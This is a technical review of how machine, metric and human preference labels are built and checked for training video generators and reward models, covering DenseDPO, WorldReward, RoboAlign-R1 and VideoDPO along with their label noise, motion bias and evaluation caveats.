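| Labels | Text alignment | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| VisionReward, whole clips | 0.785 | 0.347 | 0.521 | 0.622 |
| GPT-o3, whole clips | 0.759 | 0.284 | 0.506 | 0.621 |
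| GPT-o3, segments | 0.842 | 0.368 | 0.598 | 0.672 |
| Human, segments | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |

GPT-o3's segment labels produced 77% of the gain in text alignment that human labels did, 96% of the gain in visual quality and 88% of the gain in temporal consistency. This is impressive for a model with no training on video preferences, but GPT-o3 labeled all 55,000 pairs, while people labeled 10,000. DenseDPO reports no run with equal numbers of labeled pairs.

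The segment rows also use a better training method, DenseDPO's loss, while the whole-clip rows use DPO with one label per pair. One experiment with human labels separates the effect of the labels from that of the loss. It combined the segment labels into one label per pair by voting, then trained on those. The result was almost the same as with ordinary whole-clip labels (0.342 against 0.341 for visual quality). This means the benefit of human segment labels came from training on each segment separately, while for GPT-o3, more accurate labels also helped.

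Training on either set of whole-clip machine labels reduced motion from 0.680 to about 0.62, even though the clips in each pair had similar motion. Small differences in motion probably remain within a pair, and a labeler can still favor the calmer clip.

All these scores come from VisionReward, which matched human preferences on only 62% of whole-clip pairs. Wu and colleagues also ran human comparisons, in which participants found more motion in DenseDPO's clips than in ordinary DPO's and rated the two methods about equal otherwise. But these appear to cover only the generator trained on human labels.

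### Wrong labels against fewer labels

To test how much label quality matters, DenseDPO randomly flipped some of its human segment labels or used fewer of them. It also trained on twice as many. The scores again come from VisionReward on VideoJAM-bench.

| Human segment labels | Text alignment | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 0.882 | 0.395 | 0.654 | 0.682 |
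| Standard set | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| 20% flipped | 0.846 | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.678 |
| Half as many | 0.806 | 0.305 | 0.589 | 0.655 |
| 40% flipped | 0.782 | 0.250 | 0.556 | 0.668 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that label quality may matter more than quantity, but their results support this only when the labels are very bad. Half the labels, all clean, gave better results than the full set with 40% flipped. Flipping 40% at random cuts the signal to a fifth of its original strength (1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2). With only 20% flipped, the full set beat the clean half on all four measures. On this evidence, a developer would do better with 10,000 labels, one in five of them wrong, than with 5,000 perfect ones. The team gives no error bars, so the smaller gaps in the table may be noise.

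The test also gives a rough idea of how useful GPT-o3's labels are. The generator trained on 55,000 GPT-labeled pairs scored 0.842, 0.368, 0.598 and 0.672, almost the same as the one trained on 10,000 human-labeled pairs with 20% flipped. GPT-o3 disagrees with people on about 30% of segments, so the larger number of labels made up for some of its errors. But random flips don't imitate systematic errors, such as GPT-o3's trouble with cartwheels, and more labels won't correct those.

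### What carries over to reward models

Most of the labeling procedure would work for a reward model. A developer could make matched pairs, query a judge about each second in both orders, and use the vote as the label for Bradley–Terry training. A reward model usually gives one score per clip, so it would need a design change to use the separate segment labels, although *WorldReward* (2026) does vote over chunks inside a reward model. Reward model training would avoid the harm DPO does to the intact parts of a losing clip, because it never raises a generator's error on that clip.

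Voting requires matched clips. In two unrelated clips, the third second of one may show a jump while the third second of the other shows the run-up, and comparing them is not very informative. Matched pairs can also be made without real footage. Wu and colleagues suggest generating both clips from the same starting image, which would keep their structure similar and allow more variety.

DenseDPO's remedy for low-motion bias transfers less well to reward models. A Bradley–Terry model learns only from differences within a pair, so if both clips move equally, the labels contain no information about how much motion people want. The model still learns to penalize artifacts, and when it later scores two unrelated clips, the stiller one will often win because it has fewer artifacts. DenseDPO's generator doesn't have this problem because its training never compares a lively clip with a still one,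 but reward models constantly have to make that comparison.

Wu and colleagues took 10,000 generated clips, made a frozen copy of each by repeating a single frame, and compared the copies with the originals using two reward models. VisionReward rated the frozen copy higher about 70% of the time, and VideoReward only 18 to 20% of the time. They attribute the difference to how the models combine their scores. VideoReward averages separate scores for looks, motion and text, while VisionReward learned its weights from overall human preferences, which favor clean clips. Consistent with this, the weights Xu and colleagues report for VisionReward are zero on all four questions about how much objects move, and positive on stable images and shapes that hold.

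VideoReward's good result may depend on the kind of clip. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) tested it on edited videos, comparing each original with two copies partly slowed by repeated frames and one frozen entirely. VideoReward gave one of the damaged copies the highest score in 76% of cases, about the 75% expected from random choice, and its separate motion score chose a damaged copy in 98%. People preferred the original to the two slowed copies in 96% and 98% of votes. VideoReward's text-alignment score favored the originals, so its averaged score may have resisted freezing in DenseDPO's test mainly because the prompts there described actions that a frozen clip can't show.

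To fix this, the same team did the reverse of DenseDPO and trained a reward model on pairs that differ only in motion, with the original always preferred to the slowed copy. It also added pairs in which the losing clip jitters at random, since otherwise the model could learn that more movement is always better. With this training and frame-to-frame differences as an extra input, the model never ranked a damaged copy first on the main test set.

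A third option keeps ordinary unrelated pairs and corrects for the bias afterward. *McSc* (2025) found that its reward model's motion scores tended to fall as its other quality scores rose, so it gives less weight in DPO training to pairs whose winning video has little motion. This needs no real footage, but it depends on accurate motion scores.

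## Gemini labels audited by GPT-5.5 and by people: WorldReward

DenseDPO's only check on GPT-o3's labels was to ask every question in both orders. The *WorldReward* team, from Fudan University, Tencent and several other institutions, added two checks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labels the pairs, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looks for mistakes in those labels, and people review the agent's corrections. A student model with 9 billion parameters, trained on the resulting labels, agrees with human raters more often than either Gemini or GPT-5.5 does. The team also trained a student on the labels from each stage, which shows how much each check contributed.

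### Clips that must follow camera commands

A camera-conditioned world model is a video generator that a user steers, much like a video game. It starts from an image and a caption, receives a series of commands such as "move forward" or "turn the camera left", and generates what the camera would see. A clip can fail by moving smoothly in the wrong direction, or by following the commands while the buildings lose their shape.

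You can see whether a video follows a command. When the camera moves forward, objects should look larger, and when it tilts up, they should slide down the frame while new scenery enters at the top. But each command lasts only about half a second, so a judge that sees a few frames from the whole clip can easily miss it. Showing the judge every frame doesn't help much, because one bad turn is easy to miss in a long input.

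The team therefore cuts each pair into chunks of four actions and gives the judge six images per chunk: the source image, a grid with the start, middle and end frames of every action in both clips, and four close-up panels, each comparing the first and last frames of one action. The judge picks a winner for each action and then an overall action winner for the chunk. It also compares the clips on three visual criteria (stability over time, plausible motion, and freedom from artifacts) and picks an overall visual winner. The clip that wins more chunks wins the pair, much as in DenseDPO's segment voting, and the pair is a tie if the counts are equal.

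This task helps guard against low-motion bias because a nearly still clip does not follow its commands. The human reference labels also penalize stillness. According to the dataset card for the team's test set, *WorldReward Bench*, the motion question asks which video is "genuinely generating new content" rather than sliding a static texture across the screen.

### From 50,000 pairs to 100,000 labeled chunks

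The team combined source images and captions with 224 camera paths of 11 steps each. For each combination, two of eight generators each made a clip, for a total of 50,000 pairs. Some generators accept only certain commands, so the team gave each pair only commands that both generators support, to prevent a clip from losing just because its generator didn't support a command. An empty slot for the source image brings each path to 12 slots, or three chunks. The team sampled about 100,000 of the resulting 150,000 chunks for labeling.

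Gemini labeled each chunk and wrote out its reasons. The GPT-5.5 agent then audited the label in several rounds:

1. It starts from Gemini's verdict and opens the source image and the frame grid.
2. It lists the judgments that look doubtful or don't fit what it has seen.
3. It opens the close-up panel for one of the doubtful actions, and can return to earlier images to cross-check.
4. When it needs no more evidence, it either keeps the verdict or proposes specific edits.

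The team chose an agent because it can focus on the disputed action, whereas a model that receives all the images in one request has to finish its inspection in a single answer.

The agent left 57.9% of the annotations unchanged and revised 42.1%. Most revisions changed only the written reasons. The table shows the published breakdown converted to shares of all annotations.

| What the agent changed | Share of revised annotations | Share of all annotations |
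|---|---|---|
| Reasons only | 67.4% | 28.4% |
| Winner on an individual criterion only | 23.8% | 10.0% |
| Overall winner of the chunk only | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Both kinds of winner | 7.9% | 3.3% |

The agent therefore changed at least one winner in about 13.7% of all annotations and an overall chunk winner in only about 3.7%, although the audit touched two annotations in five.

Human reviewers then looked at the agent's edits beside the images and confirmed 87.0% of them. The team calls this review "stratified", which suggests that people saw a sample of the edits, but doesn't say how many.

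### Mistakes that neither check can catch

The 87.0% shows that the agent's corrections were usually right. It doesn't measure how many of Gemini's mistakes the agent missed, because people reviewed only the annotations the agent had revised. If Gemini and GPT-5.5 made the same mistake, the agent kept the label and nobody reviewed it.

The benchmark results give a rough idea of how common this could be. Gemini's choice on action differed from the human label on 34% of pairs, and GPT-5.5's differed on 26%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 9% of pairs (0.342 × 0.258 = 0.088). The true overlap is probably larger because some pairs are hard for any model, and it could be as high as 26%. The agent may also miss mistakes that GPT-5.5 would avoid when judging from scratch, because it starts from Gemini's verdict and looks for reasons to change it.

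More labels can't fix these shared mistakes because they are systematic. People could measure them with little extra work by also checking a random sample of the unrevised annotations. If 10% of the unrevised annotations were wrong, a sample of 500 would estimate that rate to within about three percentage points.

### Agreement with people on 760 pairs

The test set has 760 pairs with new images and new, longer camera paths of 23 steps. Three annotators judged each pair separately on action, appearance and motion, choosing the left clip, the right clip or a tie. They didn't know which generators had made the clips. The majority decided the label, and a fourth annotator settled cases with no majority. A model's answer counts as correct only if it matches this label, including when the label is a tie.

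| Model | Action | Appearance | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldReward (the student) | 77.63% | 81.32% | 73.03% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.79% | 80.13% | 60.79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.21% | 79.87% | 69.47% |
| DepthAnything3 | 70.53% | n/a | n/a |
| VideoReward | n/a | 61.32% | 40.13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (the student before training) | 48.42% | 48.29% | 43.82% |

The student got 26 more pairs right than GPT-5.5 on action, 11 more on appearance and 27 more on motion. With 760 pairs, a difference of 11 could easily be chance. The other two differences are more convincing, but still only about twice the likely sampling error.

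DepthAnything3, a conventional tool that estimates the camera's path from the geometry of the frames, matched people on action more often than Gemini did, so it could have supplied better action labels than the first teacher. But on paintings and other artistic images, it agreed with people only 39.34% of the time. VideoReward agreed with people on motion 40.13% of the time, which is worse than chance if ties are rare. Its agreement was lowest, at 31.51%, on paths where the camera moves without turning, so it usually picked the clip people had rejected. A preference for clips that move less would explain this, but the team didn't test for one.

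Ties seem to be rare. In 45 pairs from the published benchmark, people chose a tie in only 4 of 135 judgments. This helps the student, because its training chunks have no ties among their overall winners.

The team doesn't report how often its annotators agreed with one another, so 77.63% could be close to the human ceiling or well below it. The benchmark also uses mostly the same generators as the training data, so the student could have scored higher by recognizing a generator's style.

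### How the student beat its teachers

A student model can do better than the teacher models that labeled its training data. One way is by averaging out the teachers' mistakes, which works when the mistakes are random. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes this as correcting wrong labels, and adds that a student can also extend what it learned to cases where its teacher was unsure.

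Averaging did little for WorldReward. The table shows the student's agreement with people after training on the labels from each stage.

| Training labels | Action | Appearance | Motion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 66.84% | 78.92% | 60.31% | 68.69% |
| Gemini, audited by GPT-5.5 | 75.84% | 80.46% | 71.52% | 75.94% |
| Gemini, audited by GPT-5.5, then human review | 77.63% | 81.32% | 73.03% | 77.33% |

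The student trained only on Gemini's labels averaged 68.69%, almost the same as Gemini itself (68.90%). The same student model later reached 77.33%, so its ability wasn't the limit. Gemini's mistakes were probably consistent, and the student learned them too.

The audit helped the most, raising the student's average by 7.25 points. The student gained 9.0 points on action and 11.2 on motion, where GPT-5.5 beats Gemini by 8.4 and 8.7 points. It gained 1.5 on appearance, where the two judges are about equal. After the audit, the student was only 0.6 to 2.1 points ahead of GPT-5.5, so it had mostly caught up with the better of its two teachers.

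Human review added another 0.9 to 1.8 points, roughly half of the student's final lead over GPT-5.5. The other half may come from the agent's slower inspection, since it can spend several rounds on a single chunk and the student learns from the results. The two teachers may also make different mistakes, so that each corrects some of the other's.

Research on students that start out stronger than their teachers offers a similar explanation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75% because the two have complementary knowledge. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves for simple models that a student can learn easy features from its teacher and draw harder ones from its own broader pretraining. But WorldReward's student performed close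 to chance before training, so it probably had little to add. Any complementary knowledge must have come mainly from the two teachers and the human reviewers.

The size of the audit's effect on action is still hard to explain. The agent changed the overall winner of at most 3.7% of chunks, yet agreement on action rose by 9 points. The corrected reasons may account for much of the gain. The student writes its analysis before naming a winner, so training on wrong descriptions of camera movement could lead it to wrong verdicts. A separate experiment supports the idea that reasons matter. With the same examples and final labels, students averaged 72.47% when trained without reasons, 74.94% with a short comparison of the two clips, and 77.33% with a full analysis of each clip.

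Small differences between the stages deserve some caution. Several of the percentages don't match a whole number of pairs out of 760 (75.84% would be 576.4 pairs). They may be averages over several runs, but the team doesn't mention repeated runs.

Two further experiments would help separate the explanations. Training a student on labels the GPT-5.5 agent made from scratch would show whether Gemini's labels contributed anything. Having Gemini audit its own labels would show whether the benefit came from using a different model or just from checking the labels again.

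Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, got a similar result for videos of robots. Their 4-billion-parameter student scored 77.96% on their own benchmark, just below the 78.09% of its teacher, GPT-5-mini. They also cleaned the labels before training, but without a second model. The teacher had scored individual clips and compared them in pairs, and the two kinds of label contradicted each other in 20.15% of cases. The researchers trusted the comparisons and changed the scores as little as possible to remove the contradictions. The student narrowly passed its teacher, at 78.57%, only when they also adjusted the student's scores at test time.

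### Balancing the order of the clips

In the original labels, clip A won on action in 62.5% of the chunks and on visual quality in 54.4%. A student could learn that A is usually better. To prevent this, the team copied about 25,000 chunks with the more common outcomes, swapped the two clips in each copy, and rewrote the labels and reasons to match. The training set grew from 99,954 to 124,942 chunks, and A and B now win equally often on both questions.

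Swapping stops the student from using position as a clue, but it doesn't correct the labels. If Gemini wrongly chose a clip because it came first, the swapped copy still labels that clip the winner, so the student sees the mistake twice. The 62.5% may come from this position bias, or the team may have placed the stronger generators first more often. DenseDPO's order check would catch many of the mistakes caused by position.

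The team also tested whether the trained student depends on clip order by shuffling the two clips separately in every chunk of the benchmark, then converting the answers back before voting. Agreement fell by 1.24 points on action, 0.53 on appearance and 0.95 on motion. These drops are small, but this isn't a strict test of position bias. If the student favored whichever clip came first, the original order would bias all six chunks of a pair toward the same clip, while shuffling would let the bias partly cancel out and could therefore help the model. Judging every pair in both orders and counting how often the winner changes would be a more direct test.

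### Training a generator with the student

WorldReward learns to write the analysis and the verdict as text instead of giving each clip a score, so its training doesn't use the Bradley–Terry formula. To get a reward for training a generator, the team generates several versions of the next few seconds of video and has WorldReward compare every pair. A version's reward is its share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A version that beats two of the three others and ties with the third gets (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83. Action and visual quality have separate rewards.

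WorldReward uses its reward model to train HY-WorldPlay 1.5, one of the eight generators. It compares the result with WorldCompass, which trains the same generator in the same way but takes its rewards from a geometry estimate and the image model HPSv3. On the longest clips with combined commands, the original generator carried out 19.70% of commands correctly, compared with 54.82% after training with WorldCompass and 56.40% after training with WorldReward. The HPSv3 score was 1.02 for WorldReward and 0.73 for WorldCompass, which is impressive because only WorldCompass trains on that score.

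The team also asked people to compare the two generators on 200 pairs of clips, with three judgments per pair. People preferred the WorldReward version on visual quality in 48.9% of judgments and WorldCompass in 25.2%. The split on action was 39.8% to 34.8%, a gap small enough to be chance. GPT-5.5 favored the same generator on both questions, but its preference isn't independent evidence because it also audited the labels.

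The student was also tested against the same human judgments. It agreed with 70.3% of them on action and 72.9% on visual quality, compared with 69.1% and 72.0% for GPT-5.5, and the margins of error overlap heavily. The student lost most of its benchmark lead on these clips, which include some from a generator absent from its training data. Part of that lead may have come from familiar generators, but these clips may also have been closer in quality, which makes any two judges harder to tell apart.

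A 27-billion-parameter version is also available. CodeGoat24's model card, *WorldReward qwen38 27b*, has no benchmark scores, so it isn't clear whether a larger student model learns more from the same kind of labels.

### Labels that keep up with the generator: RoboAlign-R1

The WorldReward team checked its labels once, before training the student. But a generator changes as it trains, and its clips may come to differ from those the student learned from. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *ROBOALIGN-R1* by keeping the teacher involved throughout. Their generator predicts videos of robots handling objects.

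The teacher is an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model trained on 10,000 scored videos. Half were generated, 3,550 were deliberately damaged copies of real footage, and the rest were intact real footage. People scored the generated videos, and fixed rules set the scores of the damaged ones according to the type and severity of damage. The teacher rates each video on six criteria worth 10 points in total, including whether the robot follows its instruction and whether objects obey physics.

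The teacher takes about 2.8 seconds per video, too slow for a training run that needs thousands of scores. Wu, Li and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller student, with 98 million parameters, to reproduce the teacher's scores in about 20 milliseconds. WorldReward's student is slower because it writes out its reasoning for every pair, and a group of eight clips has 28 pairs.

At regular intervals during generator training, the teacher scores a batch of the generator's latest clips and the student trains on those scores. With this recalibration, the finished generator averaged 8.52 points out of 10, compared with 8.09 when the student learned from the teacher only once. The improvement is plausible but less certain than it looks, because the teacher also graded the finished generators.

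Recalibration keeps the student close to the teacher, so the student's quality still depends on the teacher's. Wu, Li and colleagues tested the student on 50 videos with human scores. It ordered 87.6% of the possible pairs as people did, compared with 73.8% for GPT-4.1 and 62.4% for the same vision-language model before training. The sample is small, and the scores ranged from very low to perfect, so many of the pairs must have been easy. In a small blinded study, people preferred the trained generator's videos to those of three competitors in 59.3% to 66.7% of comparisons. This is better evidence that the rewards worked, since it doesn't rely on the teacher, but it compares whole systems and doesn't isolate the effect of recalibration.

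## Automatic quality metrics as labels: VideoDPO

DenseDPO and WorldReward used large general models to compare clips. *VideoDPO* instead labels clips with seven automatic metrics and a fixed rule that combines their scores. Each metric uses a small, specialized model to score one property, such as sharpness or smoothness. The method dates from December 2024 and was the first well-known pipeline to train a video generator on pairs labeled entirely by automatic metrics.

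Later work on training generators has mostly used other labels. DenseDPO used labels from people and GPT-o3, and *SIPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 pairs labeled by people. But VideoDPO's pairs are still in use. At least two general reward models were trained on them, and the developers of one describe their training set as human preferences.

### How OmniScore rates a clip

OmniScore combines metrics from VBench. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) explains how each metric works, and VideoDPO's appendix gives the weights.

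| Component | How it works | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging quality | MUSIQ, a model trained on ratings of smartphone photos, looks for blur, noise and over-exposure in each frame | 4 |
| Aesthetic quality | The LAION aesthetic predictor rates how attractive each frame is | 4 |
| Subject consistency | DINO, an image model, compares the subject's appearance across frames | 4 |
| Temporal flickering | RAFT, a motion estimator, finds still frames, and the metric measures how much their pixels change | 4 |
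| Motion smoothness | An interpolation model reconstructs dropped frames, and the metric compares them with the originals | 4 |
| Dynamic degree | RAFT estimates how much the clip moves | 4 |
| Text match | ViCLIP, a video-text model, compares the clip with the prompt | 1 |

Some of these scores have a narrow range, so VideoDPO rescales them to run from 0 to 1. For smoothness, flicker and subject consistency, it uses the lowest and highest values that Huang and colleagues published for VBench as the limits for rescaling.

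The appendix doesn't give the formula for combining the scores. If OmniScore is a weighted average, text match has a weight of 1/25. Suppose a prompt asks for a dog catching a frisbee. Clip A shows both and gets 0.8 for text match, while clip B leaves out the frisbee and gets 0.5. This adds only 0.3 × 1/25 = 0.012 to A's lead. If B is slightly sharper, with an imaging quality score 0.08 higher, it gains 0.08 × 4/25 = 0.0128. With the other scores equal, B gets the higher OmniScore, though many people would choose A.

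The components also conflict on motion. A frozen clip scores nearly perfectly on subject consistency, flicker and smoothness, which have a combined weight of 12. Only dynamic degree, with a weight of 4, rewards movement. Huang and colleagues added that metric to VBench because static clips scored so well on the others.

VBench measures flicker only on clips made from prompts for still scenes, and discards any that contain motion. OmniScore applies all seven metrics, including flicker, to every clip, and VideoDPO doesn't explain how OmniScore scores flicker in a clip with no still frames.

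### From four clips to one weighted pair

VideoDPO took 10,000 prompts from VidProM and generated four clips for each, using the model it aimed to improve. It then paired the highest-scoring clip with the lowest-scoring one for each prompt, which gave 10,000 pairs. It did this for three generators, VideoCrafter2, T2V-Turbo and CogVideo.

Both clips in a pair come from the same generator, so a reward model trained on these pairs can't learn to pick winners by recognizing which generator made them. But each pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring of four clips. The winner is often the clip that the metrics overrate the most, so any systematic error in OmniScore is likely to be larger among winners than among clips in general.

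Some pairs have nearly equal scores. The team therefore gives each pair a weight in the DPO loss:

w = (β / √(p(s_W) · p(s_L)))^α

Here s_W and s_L are the scores of the winner and the loser, and p is the share of all clips whose scores fall in the same 0.01-wide band. Pairs with unusual scores get more weight, and α sets the strength of this effect. The factor β scales every weight equally.

Suppose 2% of clips fall in the same score band as the winner and 0.5% fall in the same band as the loser. The square root of 0.02 × 0.005 is 0.01. With VideoDPO's settings of β = 1 and α = 0.72, the pair's weight is (1 / 0.01)^0.72 = 27.5. If both clips instead fall in bands that each hold 8% of clips, the weight is (1 / 0.08)^0.72 = 6.2. The first, rarer pair therefore counts about 4.5 times as much.

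VideoDPO's weighting formula depends on how rare the scores are, not on the gap between them, although the team meant it to emphasize pairs with a clear difference in quality. If both clips fall in the same score band and that band holds only 0.5% of clips, the pair's weight is (1 / 0.005)^0.72 = 45 even though the scores are almost equal. This could happen when a very easy or very hard prompt gives all four clips similar, extreme scores.

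### Which choices mattered

The team tested variations of the method on VideoCrafter2. The table shows VBench's total score, which combines 16 metrics.

| Training pairs | VBench total |
|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 80.44 |
| Best clip against worst (the full method) | 81.93 |
| Every clip against every lower-scoring clip | 81.32 |
| Best clip against each of the others | 80.80 |
| Each of the others against the worst clip | 80.73 |
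| Least distinct 25% of pairs removed | 81.42 |
| Least distinct 50% removed | 81.29 |
| Least distinct 75% removed | 80.08 |
| Half of the prompts | 80.83 |
| A quarter of the prompts | 80.21 |
| Labels from text match alone | 80.20 |
| Labels from aesthetic quality alone | 79.65 |
| Labels from subject consistency alone | 77.05 |
| Separate pairs for each of four metrics | 78.26 |

Pairing the best clip with the worst did better than using up to six times as many pairs from the same clips. The team concludes that the average quality of the pairs matters more than their number.

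Quantity also matters. Removing the least distinct 75% of pairs left the generator slightly worse than before training. VideoDPO suggests that losing prompts caused this, and its figures support that explanation. Training on the most distinct quarter of pairs worked about as well as training on a quarter of the prompts (80.08 against 80.21). With half the data, keeping the most distinct pairs helped a little (81.29 against 80.83). Pairs with small gaps are apparently worth keeping because their prompts add variety.

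Each run trained on a single metric also scored below the original generator. Training on subject consistency alone lowered even subject consistency, from 96.85 to 94.25. Using a metric to rank clips doesn't necessarily improve the generator on that metric. Training on 10,000 pairs for each of four metrics did badly too, perhaps because the labels conflicted. A clip with a lot of motion could win on dynamic degree and lose on smoothness, so training would push the generator in opposite directions.

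The evidence for re-weighting is less reliable. The team reports that the total VBench score rose from 80.89 without it to 81.51 at α = 0.5 and 81.93 at α = 1. But the same scores, including the separate ones for quality and text, also appear in the results for two, three and four clips per prompt. This is probably a copying error, and it isn't clear which experiment the numbers belong to. The paper also labels α = 1 as its own setting in the results but gives 0.72 in the description of the training.

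### What happened to motion

Training reduced motion in only one of the three generators.

| Generator | Dynamic degree before | Dynamic degree after | VBench total before | VBench total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 42.50 | 32.64 | 80.44 | 81.93 |
| T2V-Turbo | 27.78 | 29.86 | 80.95 | 81.80 |
| CogVideo | 31.25 | 38.89 | 79.30 | 79.80 |

The number of moving clips fell by nearly a quarter for VideoCrafter2 and rose by about as large a share for CogVideo. T2V-Turbo's small rise could be chance. These results are better than those of ordinary DPO on human labels in the DenseDPO experiments, where low-motion bias reduced motion on both sets of test prompts. Including dynamic degree in the score probably helped. If OmniScore treats a clip as either moving or static, as VBench does, a moving clip gets a large bonus of 4/25 = 0.16 points over a static one.

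The loss in VideoCrafter2 still matters because that generator had the largest overall gain. Its motion also became less smooth (97.73 to 92.18), and its subjects and backgrounds became slightly less consistent. Even so, its combined quality score rose from 82.20 to 83.07. Aesthetic quality hardly changed, so the rise must have come from flicker or imaging quality, the two quality metrics missing from the team's breakdown. A gain in either would reflect cleaner images rather than better movement.

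### Testing VBench-based labels on VBench

VideoDPO labels its training pairs with VBench's metrics and then evaluates the trained generator on VBench. Six of OmniScore's seven components are among VBench's seven quality metrics, and the published VBench totals fit a formula in which quality counts for 80%. A generator could therefore raise its total by learning to score well on these metrics, whether or not people like its clips more.

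The test is only partly circular. VideoCrafter2's score for matching the prompt rose from 73.42 to 77.38, which accounts for slightly more than half of the gain in its total. Most of the metrics behind the prompt-matching score use models that OmniScore doesn't, such as an object detector. The labels didn't directly target the share of frames showing all the requested objects, which rose from 40.66% to 52.29%, or the score for generating the right scene, which rose from 55.29% to 71.07%. But the prompt-matching scores of the other two generators fell slightly, so their whole gain came from the quality metrics.

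VideoDPO includes no human comparison. The closest substitutes are HPS v2 and PickScore, image reward models trained on human choices, and their scores barely changed. For VideoCrafter2, HPS v2 rose from 0.258 to 0.261 and PickScore stayed at 20.65. For T2V-Turbo, HPS v2 fell slightly and PickScore rose slightly. Both models score still frames, so they could miss better motion, but their scores would probably have risen more if the clips looked much better.

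A later human study gives some reason to trust small differences in VBench totals. Yang and colleagues trained CogVideoX-2B on human-labeled pairs with three versions of DPO and asked annotators to rank the results on 200 prompts. The annotators' ranking largely matched VBench's. SIPO, the final method, came first in 67% of rankings and had the highest VBench total, by only about 0.2 points. People could therefore notice VideoDPO's gain of 1.49 points on VideoCrafter2. But Yang and colleagues didn't train on VBench's metrics, so their generator had less opportunity than VideoDPO's to exploit them.

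### How well VBench's metrics match human choices

Huang and colleagues checked each of VBench's 16 metrics against human judgments. They used four generators, roughly 100 prompts per metric and five clips per generator for each prompt, which gives about 3,000 pairs per metric. Annotators judged one property at a time and could call a tie. The researchers calculated each generator's win rate according to the annotators and according to the metric, counting a tie as half a win, and correlated the two sets of four win rates.

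The correlations ranged from 60.73% for color to 99.80% for motion smoothness. They were 82.09% for dynamic degree, 88.73% for temporal flickering, 92.16% for imaging quality and 93.27% for overall text match. Huang and colleagues call this Spearman's correlation, but the figure for dynamic degree matches the Pearson correlation calculated from the published win rates. Pearson's correlation depends on the size of the differences as well as their order.

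Each of these figures is based on only four generators, and with four points a Pearson correlation has to exceed about 95% to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Of the seven metrics in OmniScore, only motion smoothness, aesthetic quality and subject consistency exceed that threshold.

A high correlation across generators is also weak evidence that a metric is accurate on individual pairs, which are what VideoDPO labels. Suppose people prefer generator A's clip to generator B's 70% of the time, and a metric agrees with them on a random 60% of pairs. A would then win 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time by the metric. If the metric makes random errors at the same rate for every generator, all the win rates shrink toward 50% in proportion, so the correlation would be 100% even though the metric mislabels 40% of pairs.

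The published win rates show that some metrics often disagree with people on individual pairs. On flicker, CogVideo won 29.96% of its comparisons according to the metric and 5.96% according to people, so the two results must have differed on at least 24% of CogVideo's pairs, counting a tie against a win as a difference. VideoDPO's task is probably harder, because four clips from one generator tend to be more alike than clips from four different generators.

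*VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang et al., 2025) repeated the check with newer generators, including Sora and Kling 1.6. Its 18 metrics cover properties that the original suite leaves out, such as physics, human anatomy and complex plots, and many use a vision-language model to answer questions about the clip. For the nine metrics on human figures, creativity and physics, the correlations ranged from 81.70% to 99.46%.

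This check again compares only four generators, and win rates can correlate highly while differing greatly in scale. On mechanics, which covers effects such as gravity and buoyancy, human win rates for the four generators were all between 48.78% and 51.20%, so people saw almost no difference between them. The metric's win rates ranged from 43.47% to 57.57%, yet the correlation was 93.56%. Labels from this metric would show clear winners and losers where people barely notice a difference.

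Zheng and colleagues also report that recent generators do so well on some of the original VBench metrics that those metrics are close to saturation. OmniScore uses the original metrics, so it would have more trouble separating clips from current generators. It also has no component for the faults that are still common, such as a person biting into a hamburger that never gets smaller.

### How the pairs reached later reward models

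Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, used all 10,000 VideoDPO pairs to train UnifiedReward, a 7-billion-parameter model that judges images, videos and answers to questions about them. They describe their training set as a "large-scale human preference dataset". The VideoDPO pairs are only about 4% of its 236,000 examples, but they are the only ones that compare two generated videos. Another 56,600 examples have human scores for single generated videos.

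UnifiedReward still picked the preferred clip on VideoGen-RewardBench 79.3% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 73.9% for VideoReward. Most of its improvement over the base model came from data other than the video-generation data. The base model scored 50.2%, which is chance. Training on the video-generation data alone raised this to 62.4%, adding image-generation data raised it to 70.7%, and adding question-answering data raised it to 79.3%. Wang and colleagues don't separate the effect of the VideoDPO pairs from that of the human scores, so it isn't clear whether the metric labels helped.

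The same team then used UnifiedReward to label new pairs and trained T2V-Turbo on them by DPO. The trained model's VBench total was 82.10, compared with 81.80 using VideoDPO's labels. The difference is small, and the team probably got clearer pairs because it chose each one from ten clips, while VideoDPO chose from four. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because UnifiedReward's training labels for comparing videos were based on VBench, which also scored the result.

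Wang, Huo and colleagues (CVPR 2026) argue in *MSRL* that human-labeled preferences for images and video are too scarce and costly for large-scale training. They therefore train their general reward model first on about 400,000 text preferences, then on image and video pairs with a written caption in place of each image or video, and finally on the images and videos themselves. In the two later stages, the model earns a reward when its choice matches the label.

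The supplement to *MSRL* lists 2,500 VideoDPO pairs in each of these later stages. They make up about 13% of the examples, but about half of the pairs that compare generated videos. Humans labeled the rest of those pairs, which come from the data company Rapidata.

| Stage | All examples | VideoDPO pairs | Human-labeled video pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 19,442 | 2,500 | 2,539 |
| Images and video | 20,038 | 2,500 | 2,056 |

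Metric labels fit the caption stage badly. OmniScore gives most of its weight to properties such as slight blur, flicker and uneven motion. A caption can describe a dog chasing a ball, but it usually doesn't record those properties, so someone reading only the two captions often couldn't tell which clip won. The model is still rewarded for guessing the winner, so many of these labels are probably close to random noise at this stage.

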